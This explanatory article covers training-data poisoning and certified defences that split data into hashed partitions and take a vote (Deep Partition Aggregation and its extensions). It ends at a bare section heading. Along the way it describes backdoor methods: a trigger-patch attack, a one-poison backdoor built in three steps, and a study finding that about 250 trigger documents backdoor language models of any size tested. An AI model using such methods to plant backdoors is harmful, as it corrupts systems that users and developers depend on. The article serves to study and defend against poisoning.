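# Splitting training data to limit poisoning, and what changes when the attacker knows the split

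## What is training-data poisoning, and why split the data?

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. One family of defences splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote. How well this works depends on how the data is split and partly on whether the attacker knows the details.

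A few poisoning attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files, began to misclassify one ransomware family after attackers submitted many near-copies of it through a virus-sharing platform. All of these systems kept learning from new data after their release. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, but accepts that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

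### The forms of poisoning

A spam filter might learn from a collection of emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate". An attacker could add emails to the collection, or delete or rewrite existing ones. In label flipping, the attacker changes only an email's label and leaves its text alone. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines a separate class of attack for each of these powers, and treats flipping, adding and removing as weaker than the freedom to replace examples outright. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the content but not the label. For instance, anybody can submit a file to a malware scanner, but antivirus tools decide how to label it. Clean-label poisoning tends to need more poisoned examples, but it matches many real situations better.

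Attacks also differ in their goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts them into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. An early one filled spam emails with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, so that the spam filter learned to block ordinary correspondence too. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because the model's measured accuracy drops.

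A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on one test input, or a handful, without affecting the rest. The attacker wants a particular email to pass a filter or a particular face to match, and chooses the poison with that input in mind. The defender doesn't know which input is the target. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the usual checks don't reveal the attack.

In a backdoor attack, the poison teaches the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker can later add to any input. BadNets (2017), the first well-known example, put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained model behaved normally on clean images but assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor attacker therefore has to change both the training data and the test input.

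### The poisoning budget

A defence can only guarantee something against an attacker with limits. The usual limit is the poisoning budget, which is the number of training examples the attacker may insert, delete or alter. Papers do not all count it the same way. Gao and colleagues count a replaced example as one change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count the examples that appear in either the clean or the poisoned training set but not in both, so an altered example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

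The budget is stated as a number of examples rather than a share of the training set because evidence suggests that, for backdoors in language models, a fixed number of poisoned examples stays effective as the clean data grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the model. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each dataset in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

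Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. Their main experiment tested one fairly crude behaviour, outputting gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Even so, the results are good reason to distrust any defence that relies on dilution.

### Why a single model is exposed

An ordinary model learns by adjusting one set of parameters to reduce its total error over all the training examples. Every example contributes to that total, and every prediction uses those parameters, so each poisoned example can influence any prediction. That influence is usually tiny, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that it stays tiny.

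In the extreme case, a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, as *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves under stated conditions. Its simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. Training sets the weights to roughly a sum of the training examples that the classifier has not yet fitted well, each multiplied by its label, and the attack works on that sum.

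1. The attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs. If the space has many dimensions, this direction is almost at right angles to all the clean data, which therefore have little effect on the weights along it.
2. The attacker places one example far out in that direction, with the label +1. Training has to fit this example, and with so little opposition the weight vector acquires a component along the attacker's direction.
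3. At test time the attacker adds a large step in the same direction to any input. The extra component outweighs everything else, and the classifier answers +1.

The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, a bound on how large the inputs can be, and some settings of the training procedure, but doesn't need to know any of the training examples. For neural networks with several layers, the proof requires more, including a bound on how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a defender would notice the poisoned example. In their theorem, it may have to lie very far from the rest of the data, where an outlier filter could catch it. In their tests on real datasets, however, much smaller distances were enough.

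Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on four kinds of classifier and found that the more accurate kinds, including convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable. They suggest that a model that memorises its training data is easier to mislead on a chosen input. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two standard remedies for memorisation, did not help.

### Splitting and voting

The defence limits how many models a poisoned example can affect. A fixed rule assigns every training example to one of k disjoint partitions, and the defender trains a separate base model on each partition, using no other data. For each test input, every base model votes for a class, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes, even if that is less than half (a plurality vote). An inserted poisoned example lands in one partition. It may completely ruin that partition's base model, but the other k − 1 models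 are the same as they would have been without it, so it changes at most one vote. Levine and Feizi used this observation to prove a guarantee for deep neural networks.

### Hash functions and remainders

The assignment rule is usually a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns a piece of data into a whole number. The function is deterministic, so the same example always gives the same number, whatever other examples are in the collection. Over many examples, the numbers should also spread about evenly, so that no partition ends up with far more data than another.

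Hash values are usually much larger than the number of partitions, k, so the defender divides the hash by k and uses the remainder as the partition number. This is called reduction modulo k. Suppose k is 5 and the example is a toy image of four pixels, with brightness values 12, 200, 31 and 94. Let the hash be the sum of the pixels, 337. Dividing 337 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the image goes to partition 2. Brightening one pixel by a single step raises the sum to 338, and the image goes to partition 3.

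Levine and Feizi used the pixel sum for their image experiments. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked objects. It assigns links and labels to partitions with MD5, a standard public hash function from computer security that dates from the early 1990s.

Both of these are unkeyed, so anyone who has an example can work out its partition using the defender's recipe. A keyed hash also takes a key, normally a long random number. One key may send the toy image to partition 2 and another to partition 4. The defender can then publish the recipe and keep only the key secret. The key has to be mixed in thoroughly. Adding a secret number to the pixel sum would not be enough, because two images with equal sums would still go to the same partition whatever the number was.

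### What the attacker may know

Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge under three headings: the training data, the model and the test data. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the system. For a split ensemble, "the model" is too broad a heading because it covers three different facts: the assignment rule, the key (if there is one), and how each base model votes on the input under attack.

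Suppose, for example, that five base models classify a photograph of a road sign. The models trained on partitions 0, 1 and 2 vote "stop", and the other two vote "speed limit". The attacker wants "speed limit" to win, so they need to change one "stop" vote. Suppose also that changing a base model's vote takes ten poisoned examples, all in that model's partition.

If the attacker does not know the rule, ten examples will scatter, about two to a partition, and probably have no effect. If the attacker knows the rule and it has no key, they can compute each example's partition before submitting it, and can prepare ten that all land in the same one. If the rule is a keyed hash with a secret key, the examples scatter again, even if the attacker knows everything except the key. An attacker who can choose the partition still needs the third kind of knowledge, the votes, to decide which one to target.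 For example, ten examples in partition 4 would be wasted because that model already votes "speed limit".

These facts are distinct, but an attacker can work out some of them from others. An attacker who has the clean training data, the rule, the key and the training procedure can train copies of the base models and get their votes. In Levine and Feizi's implementation, the copies could be exact, because each base model's random seed is its partition number. An attacker without the clean data can collect similar data and train substitute models on it to guess the votes. Votes can also leak directly, for example if a service returns each base model's answer along with the final one.

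Knowing the base models also helps the defender. The basic guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example always changes the vote of the model that trains on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that someone who can inspect the base models can replace this assumption with a calculation, and so prove a larger safe budget against label flipping.

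Whether a key is secret is part of a more general question of whether the attacker sees the learner's random choices before choosing the poison. Gao and colleagues define two kinds of attacker on this basis. Their standard attacker plans the poison around random choices that are already fixed, while their "weak" attacker must choose the poison before the learner makes fresh random choices.

### Two forerunners

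Voting among models trained on separate slices of data is older than the guarantee. In 2008, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues used it in *Casting out Demons* to clean the training data of anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. They cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. These 100 models then voted on every packet in a further stretch of traffic. The researchers discarded packets that too many models classified as abnormal and trained a single detector on the rest. The later defence uses the vote to make the prediction itself rather than to filter the training data.

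On the three monitored hosts, one detector caught none of the attack packets when it was trained on the raw traffic. After training on the cleaned traffic, it caught all of them, with false alarms on at most 0.34 percent of packets. These figures come from the voting threshold that worked best, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The scheme assumed that attacks would be brief, so that each would contaminate only a few slices. Cretu and colleagues tested it without that assumption by planting one attack packet in every slice and in the traffic to be cleaned. Detection on one host fell from 100 percent to 29 percent. An attacker could have done this without inside information, because the data was split by time and sending the same packet for long enough would reach every slice.

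In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) tried bagging, an established ensemble method, as a defence against poisoning. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They argued that poisoned examples behave like outliers, whose influence bagging was known to reduce. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and a detector of attacks on websites, and called the results promising but preliminary.

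Neither project produced a certificate, which is a proven number of poisoned examples that cannot change the prediction on a given test input. Bagging makes this difficult because one poisoned example can reach most of the models. If each sample is as large as the original training set, about 63 percent of the models train on any particular example, which is enough to change the vote if all of them go wrong.

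## How does a vote over separate partitions limit the damage?

Levine and Feizi presented the procedure described earlier at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021 as Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). DPA hashes every training example, assigns it to a partition using the hash modulo k, trains one base model on each partition and takes a plurality vote. If two classes tie, the ensemble outputs the one with the smaller class number.

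The class numbers are arbitrary, for example 0 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", but the tie rule matters because it determines whether an attacker who can force at most a tie succeeds.

### The certificate

Let A be the number of votes for the winning class on some test input. For every other class, let B be its number of votes, and let t be 1 if that class would win a tie against the winning class and 0 if it would lose one. Then:

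certificate = ⌊(A − max(B + t)) / 2⌋

The maximum runs over all the other classes, so it picks out the closest rival. The half-brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi proved that the prediction stays the same as long as the attacker's insertions and deletions add up to no more than this number. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the attacker makes r insertions and deletions. An example's partition depends only on the example itself, so all the other examples stay where they were, and at most r partitions gain or lose anything.
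2. Training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. Every unchanged partition therefore produces the same base model as before, with the same vote. At most r votes change.
3. The most damaging change is a vote that moves from the winning class to the rival. The winner loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. After r changed votes, it has shrunk by at most 2r.
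4. The winning class still wins if it has at least B + t votes against every rival. That is certain if A − (B + t) was at least 2r to begin with. So r can be as large as half of A − (B + t) for the closest rival, rounded down because r is a whole number.

The proof holds for any type of base model, any data distribution and any content in the poisoned examples, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

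### Thirty votes to twenty

Suppose there are 50 partitions and two classes, the base models vote 30 to 20, and ties go to the leading class, so t is 0. The certificate is 5, half the 10-vote gap. If the attacker changes five votes, the count becomes 25 to 25 and the leading class wins the tie. A sixth changed vote makes it 24 to 26 and flips the result.

If ties go to the other class, t is 1. Half of 30 − (20 + 1) is 4.5, which rounds down to 4. After four changed votes, the leading class is still ahead by 26 to 24, but a fifth produces a tie, which the attacker wins.

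With three or more classes, the attacker can also poison models that vote for neither of the top two, but this is less efficient. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up cuts the margin by two, while moving one from any other class cuts it by only one. If the votes are 25, 15 and 10 and ties go to the leader, the certificate is again 5. An attacker who poisoned only the models voting for the third class could move all ten votes to the runner-up and still only tie.

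An altered example counts as two changes because its new version may hash to a different partition. One partition then loses an example, another gains one, and two votes can change. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of affected partitions by the insertions plus the deletions plus twice the modifications. A certificate of 5 therefore covers two altered examples but not three.

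This count is too cautious when the altered example stays in the same partition, because only one vote can then change. The example always stays there if the attacker changes only its label and the hash ignores labels, as Levine and Feizi's pixel sum does.

### Results on three image datasets

To Levine and Feizi's knowledge, DPA was the first defence to certify individual predictions against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) had bounded a model's average accuracy, assuming the test data resemble the clean training data, but did not guarantee any individual prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) certified individual predictions, but only against label flips. Jia, Cao and Gong were working on certificates for bagging at the same time, but theirs hold only with high probability.

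Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes). Clean accuracy is the ensemble's accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. The median certificate is the poisoning budget at which certified accuracy is 50 percent, meaning the ensemble classifies half of the test images correctly with a certificate at least that large.

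| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Average accuracy of a base model | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

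On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the ensemble has no median certificate because it classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack.

The MNIST results are by far the best, mainly because digits are easy to learn. With 1,200 partitions, each base model trains on about 50 images and still classifies 77 percent of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, 50 images per partition means 1,000 partitions, and the base models' accuracy is only 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The defender therefore has to use far fewer partitions on CIFAR-10, which limits the certificate, because with k partitions it cannot exceed k/2 even if all the models agree. For 50 partitions, the limit is 25.

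Voting can make the ensemble much more accurate than its base models. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, the average base model is wrong about half the time, but the ensemble is right on 93 percent of the images because the wrong votes are split among nine digits and the correct votes all go to one. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all failed on the same images, the ensemble would be no more accurate than a single base model.

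The certified budgets are small fractions of the training data, about 0.75 percent for MNIST (448 changes) and about 0.02 percent for CIFAR-10 (nine changes). The CIFAR-10 ensemble is also hard to recommend as a practical defence because it misclassifies three in ten images even without an attack.

### When the attacker can only flip labels

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change labels but not images. The images are then trustworthy, so every base model can learn from all of them, and only the labels have to be split among the models. Levine and Feizi call this variant Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA).

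The CIFAR-10 experiments first used SimCLR to train a network on all 50,000 images without labels. This network turns an image into a list of useful features. Each partition then had its own linear classifier, trained using the shared features but only the labels from that partition.

They also replaced hashing with a rule based on sorting. The defender sorts all the images by their pixel values, divides each image's position in the list by k, and uses the remainder to choose its partition. The sorting doesn't use labels, so flipping a label never moves an image and can change only one vote. Sorting also makes the partitions almost exactly equal in size, which hashing does not. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, the new rule raised the median certificate from 606 flips to 645.

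The certificate formula is the same as before, except that it counts flipped labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each linear classifier trained on about 50 labels and reached 75.83 percent accuracy, compared with 23.20 percent for a DPA base model. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 89.02 percent, and its median certificate was 392 flips, compared with the previous best of 175 from Rosenfeld and colleagues.

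In an experiment on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, Levine and Feizi used as many partitions as possible, 13,007, with one training image in each. They sorted the images into two clusters by similarity, without using the labels. Each base model then used the label of a single image. If the test image fell in the same cluster as that image, the model voted for its label, and otherwise for the other digit. The ensemble was right on 95.5 percent of the test images, and every correct prediction was certified to withstand 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8 percent of the total. The clustering had already separated nearly all the images by digit, so the labels were needed only to decide which cluster was which digit.

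SS-DPA's guarantee depends on the images being clean. A single inserted image could change the shared features, and therefore every base model. It would also push every later image one place down the sorted list, into a different partition. SS-DPA therefore gives no guarantee against inserted images. It suits a defender who collects the images and pays outsiders to label them. It would be the wrong choice for the malware scanner described earlier, because the attacker supplies the files and trusted tools supply the labels.

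The theorem also assumes that no image appears twice with different labels. A defender who has such duplicates can put all copies of an image in the same partition and count any change to their labels as one flip.

### A median for numerical predictions

When the base models predict a number, such as the price of a house, they rarely agree exactly. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, combine the outputs by taking their median, the middle value when they are in order. An attacker has to corrupt about half of the models to move the median as far as they like, whereas a single corrupted model could move the average that far by outputting an enormous number.

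A few poisoned examples may still shift the median slightly, so the user has to decide how much movement is acceptable. The user sets a limit, and the certificate is a number of insertions and deletions that cannot push the prediction past it. Let T be the number of base models, which should be odd, and let L be the number of them whose output is at or below the limit. If the median starts within the limit, then:

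certificate = L − ⌈T/2⌉

These half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose five base models output 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. The median is 4. Four outputs are within the limit and T/2 rounds up to 3, so the certificate is 4 − 3 = 1. An attacker who makes the first model output 1,000 instead of 2 moves the median to 5, which is still within the limit. Corrupting the second model in the same way moves the median to 6, which is over the limit.

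This amounts to a vote between two classes, with four models voting "within the limit" and one voting "above it". DPA's formula also gives a certificate of 1 for a four-to-one vote. If the user wants a lower limit too, the certificate is the smaller of the certificates for the two limits.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with about 2,600 training examples. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 15 percent of the actual price. A single model trained on all the data got 90.4 percent of its predictions right, but had no guarantee against changes to the training data. With 25 partitions, 82.3 percent of predictions were guaranteed to stay within 15 percent after one training example was inserted or deleted, and 57.4 percent after eight insertions or deletions.

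### When one example cannot change a vote

These certificates assume the worst case described earlier, in which one poisoned example always changes a base model's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption. When base models are harder to corrupt than that, the certificate is smaller than it could be.

In the earlier vote of 30 to 20, with ties going to the leader, the attacker has to change six votes to change the result. If each of the 30 leading models needs at least two poisoned examples before it changes its vote, the attacker needs at least 12 examples, and the certificate rises from 5 to 11. If some models need more examples than others, the attacker will target those that need the fewest, so the defender calculates the certificate by adding up the six smallest numbers and subtracting one.

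Proving that the dose is larger than one is the difficult part. Hammoudeh and Lowd did it by brute force, retraining each base model many times and leaving out a different training example each time. If the prediction stayed within the limit in every case, no single deletion could corrupt that model, so its dose was at least two. On the Ames data with 25 partitions, this raised the share of predictions certified at a budget of 12 from 11.0 to 23.7 percent. The improved figure covers only deletions, because nobody can retrain on every example that an attacker might insert.

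Label flips are easier to handle, since the defender knows all the images and all the possible labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* introduces EnsembleCert, which first computes the fewest flips that would switch each base model to each possible class. It then finds the combination of switches that would change the ensemble's prediction with the fewest total flips. The certificate is one less than that total.

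On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified up to 26.5 percent more flips in the median with 10 partitions than plain vote counting did with 1,000. That comparison used idealised, infinitely wide neural networks, for which the smallest number of flips can be calculated exactly. For networks of ordinary width, the method must use looser bounds.

### What a certificate leaves open

A wrong prediction can have a certificate, because the defender computes the certificate from the votes alone, without knowing the true class. If 30 of the 50 models give a clean photograph the same wrong label, the ensemble's wrong prediction has a certificate of 5, just as a correct one would. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, which leaves out wrong predictions.

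A certificate also does not show whether somebody has poisoned the data. The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by few enough examples, so the defender can apply it to data that may already contain poison. A certificate of 5 then means undoing up to five insertions or deletions would not have changed the prediction. If the attacker inserted 50 examples, the certificate is still 5, but it does not guarantee that the clean ensemble would have made the same prediction.

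The certificate also applies only to one exact test input. In a backdoor attack, a certificate for the original photograph does not cover the same photograph with the trigger added. The defender can compute a new certificate from the votes on the altered photograph. The new certificate bounds the poison's effect on that prediction, but the trigger might still mislead models trained on clean data.

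Finally, poisoning the training set once can affect many test inputs. Each certificate still holds, so a prediction is safe if its certificate is at least as large as the attacker's budget. Predictions with smaller certificates have no such guarantee. When the median certificate on CIFAR-10 is nine, an attack with nine insertions may still change up to half of the test predictions.

How many it could change at once is a separate question. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy treats each test input as if the attacker could spend the whole budget on it alone. Chen and colleagues point out that this often underestimates how many predictions would survive a single shared attack. Suppose 50 base models, numbered 0 to 49, vote on three photographs, each time by 30 to 20 with ties going to the leader:

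- On the first photograph, the leading votes come from models 0 to 29.
- On the second, they come from models 20 to 49.
- On the third, they come from models 0 to 19 and 40 to 49.

Each certificate is 5, so an attacker with a budget of six can change any one of the three predictions. The attacker can change at most two of them together, but counting certificates doesn't show this limit. To change a prediction with only six examples, the attacker has to corrupt six models that all vote for the leader on that photograph. Changing all three would therefore require six models that vote for the leader on all three photographs, and no model does.

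Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses which training examples to poison, within the budget, to change as many predictions as possible. The number of predictions that remain unchanged is a collective certificate for the whole test set. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore split the test set into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the changed predictions. The resulting guarantee is still valid but more cautious, because it allows for a different attack on each batch. With one input per batch, it is the same as counting individual certificates.

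## What must the assignment rule and the training satisfy for the guarantee to hold?

The proof of DPA's certificate relies on the assignment rule to ensure that one insertion or deletion changes only one partition. It also relies on the training procedure to ensure that a base model votes exactly as before if its partition has not changed.

Levine and Feizi's one condition on the assignment rule is that an example's partition may depend only on the example itself. An attacker then can't move an example to another partition by poisoning other examples, reordering the data or changing the number of examples. The rule doesn't have to be secret, random or hard to predict, so even a simple pixel sum works.

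The number of partitions, k, must stay fixed for the same reason. Suppose a defender creates one partition for every full 1,000 examples. With 49,999 examples there are 49 partitions, and inserting one more example raises the number to 50. The defender now divides every hash by 50 instead of 49, and about 98 percent of the examples move to another partition.

### Assignment by position in the file

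The simplest way to split a file is to cut it into blocks. With 20 examples and five partitions, examples 1 to 4 go to the first partition, examples 5 to 8 to the second, and so on. The partitions are equal in size, but an example's partition depends on how many examples come before it. If an attacker inserts one example at the front of the file, every other example moves down one place. The last example of each block moves into the next block, so all five partitions change and all five base models may vote differently.

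Most of the votes would probably survive, because four of the five models have at worst gained or exchanged a clean example. But a guarantee has to cover the cases where they don't. For the earlier vote of 30 to 20, the certificate formula would still give 5, even though a single insertion might change the result.

Assigning examples to partitions in turn has the same weakness. Inserting an example in the middle of the file moves every later example to the next partition but leaves the earlier ones in place, so every partition ends up with a different set of examples. Adding an example at the end would change only one partition, but the defender can't assume the attacker's examples will come last.

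Splitting by position is safe if the attacker can only replace examples in place. Gao and colleagues use consecutive blocks for this case in one of their proofs, and switch to a keyed hash when the attacker can also reorder the file. Against in-place replacement, blocks are better than hashing because a replaced example stays in its block and changes at most one vote. A certificate of 5 therefore covers five replaced examples, compared with two under hashing.

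### Sorting and trusted data

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* states the condition more generally. It divides the data into objects that the defender trusts and objects that the attacker may alter. When assigning an object, the rule may use that object and all the trusted ones, but no other object that the attacker may alter.

This explains why the sorting rule described earlier is safe against label flips but not against inserted images. An image's position in the sorted list depends on all the other images, and the defender can trust those only if the attacker can change nothing but labels.

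The general form also covers rules that let one poisoned object reach several partitions. If it can reach up to d partitions, the defender divides the certificate by d and rounds down. With d equal to 2, the certificate for the 30-to-20 vote falls from 5 to 2. For assignment by position, d equals k. The original certificate is at most k/2, so dividing it by k and rounding down always gives zero.

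### Copies of the same example

Assigning examples by a hash of their content puts all exact copies of an example in the same partition. The certificate still holds, because an extra copy changes only one partition, but the partitions can become very unequal. If one newsletter appears 10,000 times in a collection of emails, one base model trains on all 10,000 copies and the others train on none.

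This was a problem for Gao and colleagues, who wanted to prove that the ensemble both learns well and resists poison. Their proof treats each partition as a random sample from the same source, and a partition that collects every copy of a common example is not a random sample. They therefore number the copies and hash each one together with its number, using a key. The first copy of the newsletter might go to partition 7, the second to partition 31 and the third to partition 12. When there are many copies, they spread roughly evenly across the partitions.

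Strictly speaking, this violates the condition, because a copy's number depends on how many other copies there are. The guarantee still holds because the copies are identical. Three copies are always numbered 0, 1 and 2, whatever their order in the file. A fourth copy gets the number 3 and joins one partition, and the first three don't move. If the attacker deletes any of the three, the remaining two are numbered 0 and 1, and only the partition that held number 2 loses a copy.

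An attacker who submits many copies of one poisoned example gets different results from the two schemes:

- If one poisoned example is enough to change a base model's vote, ten copies can change only one vote under plain content hashing, because they all land together. With numbered copies, they can change up to ten votes. The certificate already allows for this, because it counts every copy against the poisoning budget.
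- If changing a vote takes ten examples in the same partition, plain content hashing helps the attacker. Ten exact copies are certain to land together even if the key is secret, although the attacker can't choose the partition. Numbered copies would scatter.

The second case matters only if ten copies do as much damage as ten different poisoned examples, which depends on the training. A defender can also avoid it by deleting exact copies. Levine and Feizi do this implicitly by defining the training data as a set, so a second copy with the same label has no effect. Deleting near-copies is riskier because, if the filter compares examples from different partitions, one inserted example could cause it to remove similar examples from other partitions, changing several at once.

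### Why the partitions should be about equal

The certificate is valid however unequal the partitions are. For example, a rule could send every example to partition 0 and leave the other 49 partitions empty. This rule satisfies the condition, since no example can influence where another one goes. The 49 models without data must still output something, so suppose they always vote for class 0. The ensemble then outputs class 0 for every input, with a certificate of 24 or 25. The certificate is correct, because no realistic number of poisoned examples would change the output, but a classifier that ignores its input is useless.

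Milder imbalance reduces accuracy somewhat. As Levine and Feizi explain, extra training data usually helps a model less as the amount grows. A base model trained on 30 images instead of 50 therefore loses more accuracy than one trained on 70 gains, so average accuracy is highest when all partitions are the same size.

They tested this by running their label-flipping defence once with hashed partitions and once with sorted ones. In four of the nine comparisons, sorting gave a larger median certificate:

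| Dataset | Partitions | Base model accuracy, hashed | Base model accuracy, sorted | Median certificate, hashed | Median certificate, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 78.64% | 80.77% | 460 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 55.04% | 57.65% | 606 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.35% | 75.83% | 387 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.07% | 83.60% | 174 | 176 |

In the other five, which used 50 to 250 partitions, the median certificates were identical. The ensemble's clean accuracy hardly differed in any of the nine.

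The effect is larger with many partitions partly because chance matters more when each partition is small. If a hash spread the images at random, partition sizes would typically differ from an average of 50 images by about seven, or 14 percent, and from an average of 20 by four or five, or about 22 percent. Size can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST with 1,200 partitions and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 both average 50 images per partition, but sorting raised base model accuracy by 2.13 percentage points on MNIST and only 0.48 on CIFAR-10.

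Sorting is unsafe against insertions, so a defender who is worried about them has to accept partitions of unequal size. Gao and colleagues train only on partitions that are at least a sixth of the average size, and prove that, with high probability, at least a quarter of the partitions are that large. An attacker may push a partition across the threshold, which adds or removes one voter, but this narrows the gap between two classes by at most one vote.

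The threshold should be a fixed number of examples. If the defender recalculated it from the size of the whole training set, inserting one example could raise it and disqualify several partitions that had only just reached it. The replacement attacks in the main proof can't do this because they leave that size unchanged.

### How poison can leak between base models

Even with a perfect assignment rule, the guarantee fails if information crosses from one partition to another during training. A poisoned example could then affect other base models, and even a tiny change to them could flip a close vote. Such leaks are easy to introduce by accident because ordinary machine-learning code is written for a single training set.

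Normalisation is a common example. Before training, developers usually rescale the data by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If they calculate these two constants from the whole training set, every example affects every base model. Levine and Feizi found this flaw in the published training code they built on. They called it minor and corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each partition.

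One image barely changes the constants, because pixel values have a fixed range. Other data may have no such limit. Suppose 50,000 customer records include incomes of around 40,000 dollars, and an attacker adds one record with an income of a trillion. The average rises to about 20 million and the standard deviation to more than 4 billion. After rescaling, all the genuine incomes are practically the same number, and no base model can learn anything from them.

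Processing each example separately does not break the guarantee. Histogram equalisation, for instance, evens out the brightness values within a single image. When Levine and Feizi applied it to the traffic signs with 50 partitions, clean accuracy rose from 89.20 to 91.84 percent and the median certificate rose from 20 to 23.

A shared feature extractor, such as the SimCLR network in Levine and Feizi's label-flipping defence, is safe only if the attacker can't influence its training data. The same is true of any pre-trained model that the defender downloads and fine-tunes separately on each partition. An attacker could plant a backdoor in pre-training data taken from the open web, and all k base models might inherit it. The certificate would still hold for changes to the partitioned data, but it would not cover poison in the pre-training data.

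Joint tuning is a less obvious way that one poisoned example can affect every base model. Developers often train with several settings, such as different learning rates, and keep whichever gives the best accuracy on held-out data. If that data is untrusted, one poisoned example may change which of two almost equally accurate settings they choose. The defender then trains all the base models with the other setting, and any of their votes may change. Levine and Feizi mostly took their settings from earlier work, which avoids the problem as long as nobody adjusts those settings to the untrusted data.

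The settings for each base model can also be chosen using only that model's partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* does this to decide which version of each model to keep from training. It divides each partition in half, trains on one half and keeps the version with the lowest error on the other. A poisoned example can then affect the choice for only one model.

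The order of the data matters because neural networks usually learn from a few examples at a time, and a different order gives a slightly different model. If the defender shuffles the whole dataset before splitting it, one extra example may change the order within every partition. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples inside each partition just before training. This is safe even if the attacker inserts examples, because each sort affects only the order of one model's training data.

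Finally, training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial parameters and crop the images. If the base models are trained in turn with one random-number generator, adding an example to partition 0 may change how many random numbers its model uses, so every later model would start from a different point in the sequence. Setting a fixed seed at the start of each model's training prevents this.

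The models may share a seed or use different ones, as long as the seeds don't depend on the data. Levine and Feizi compared the two on MNIST with 3,000 partitions and protection against label flips. With different seeds, the ensemble had 93.90 percent clean accuracy, compared with 91.60 percent for a shared seed, even though its base models were slightly less accurate on average. With a shared seed, the models made more of the same mistakes, possibly because they all cropped their images in the same way. However, the shared seed gave a larger median certificate, 663 flips compared with 645.

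### Links and labels in a graph

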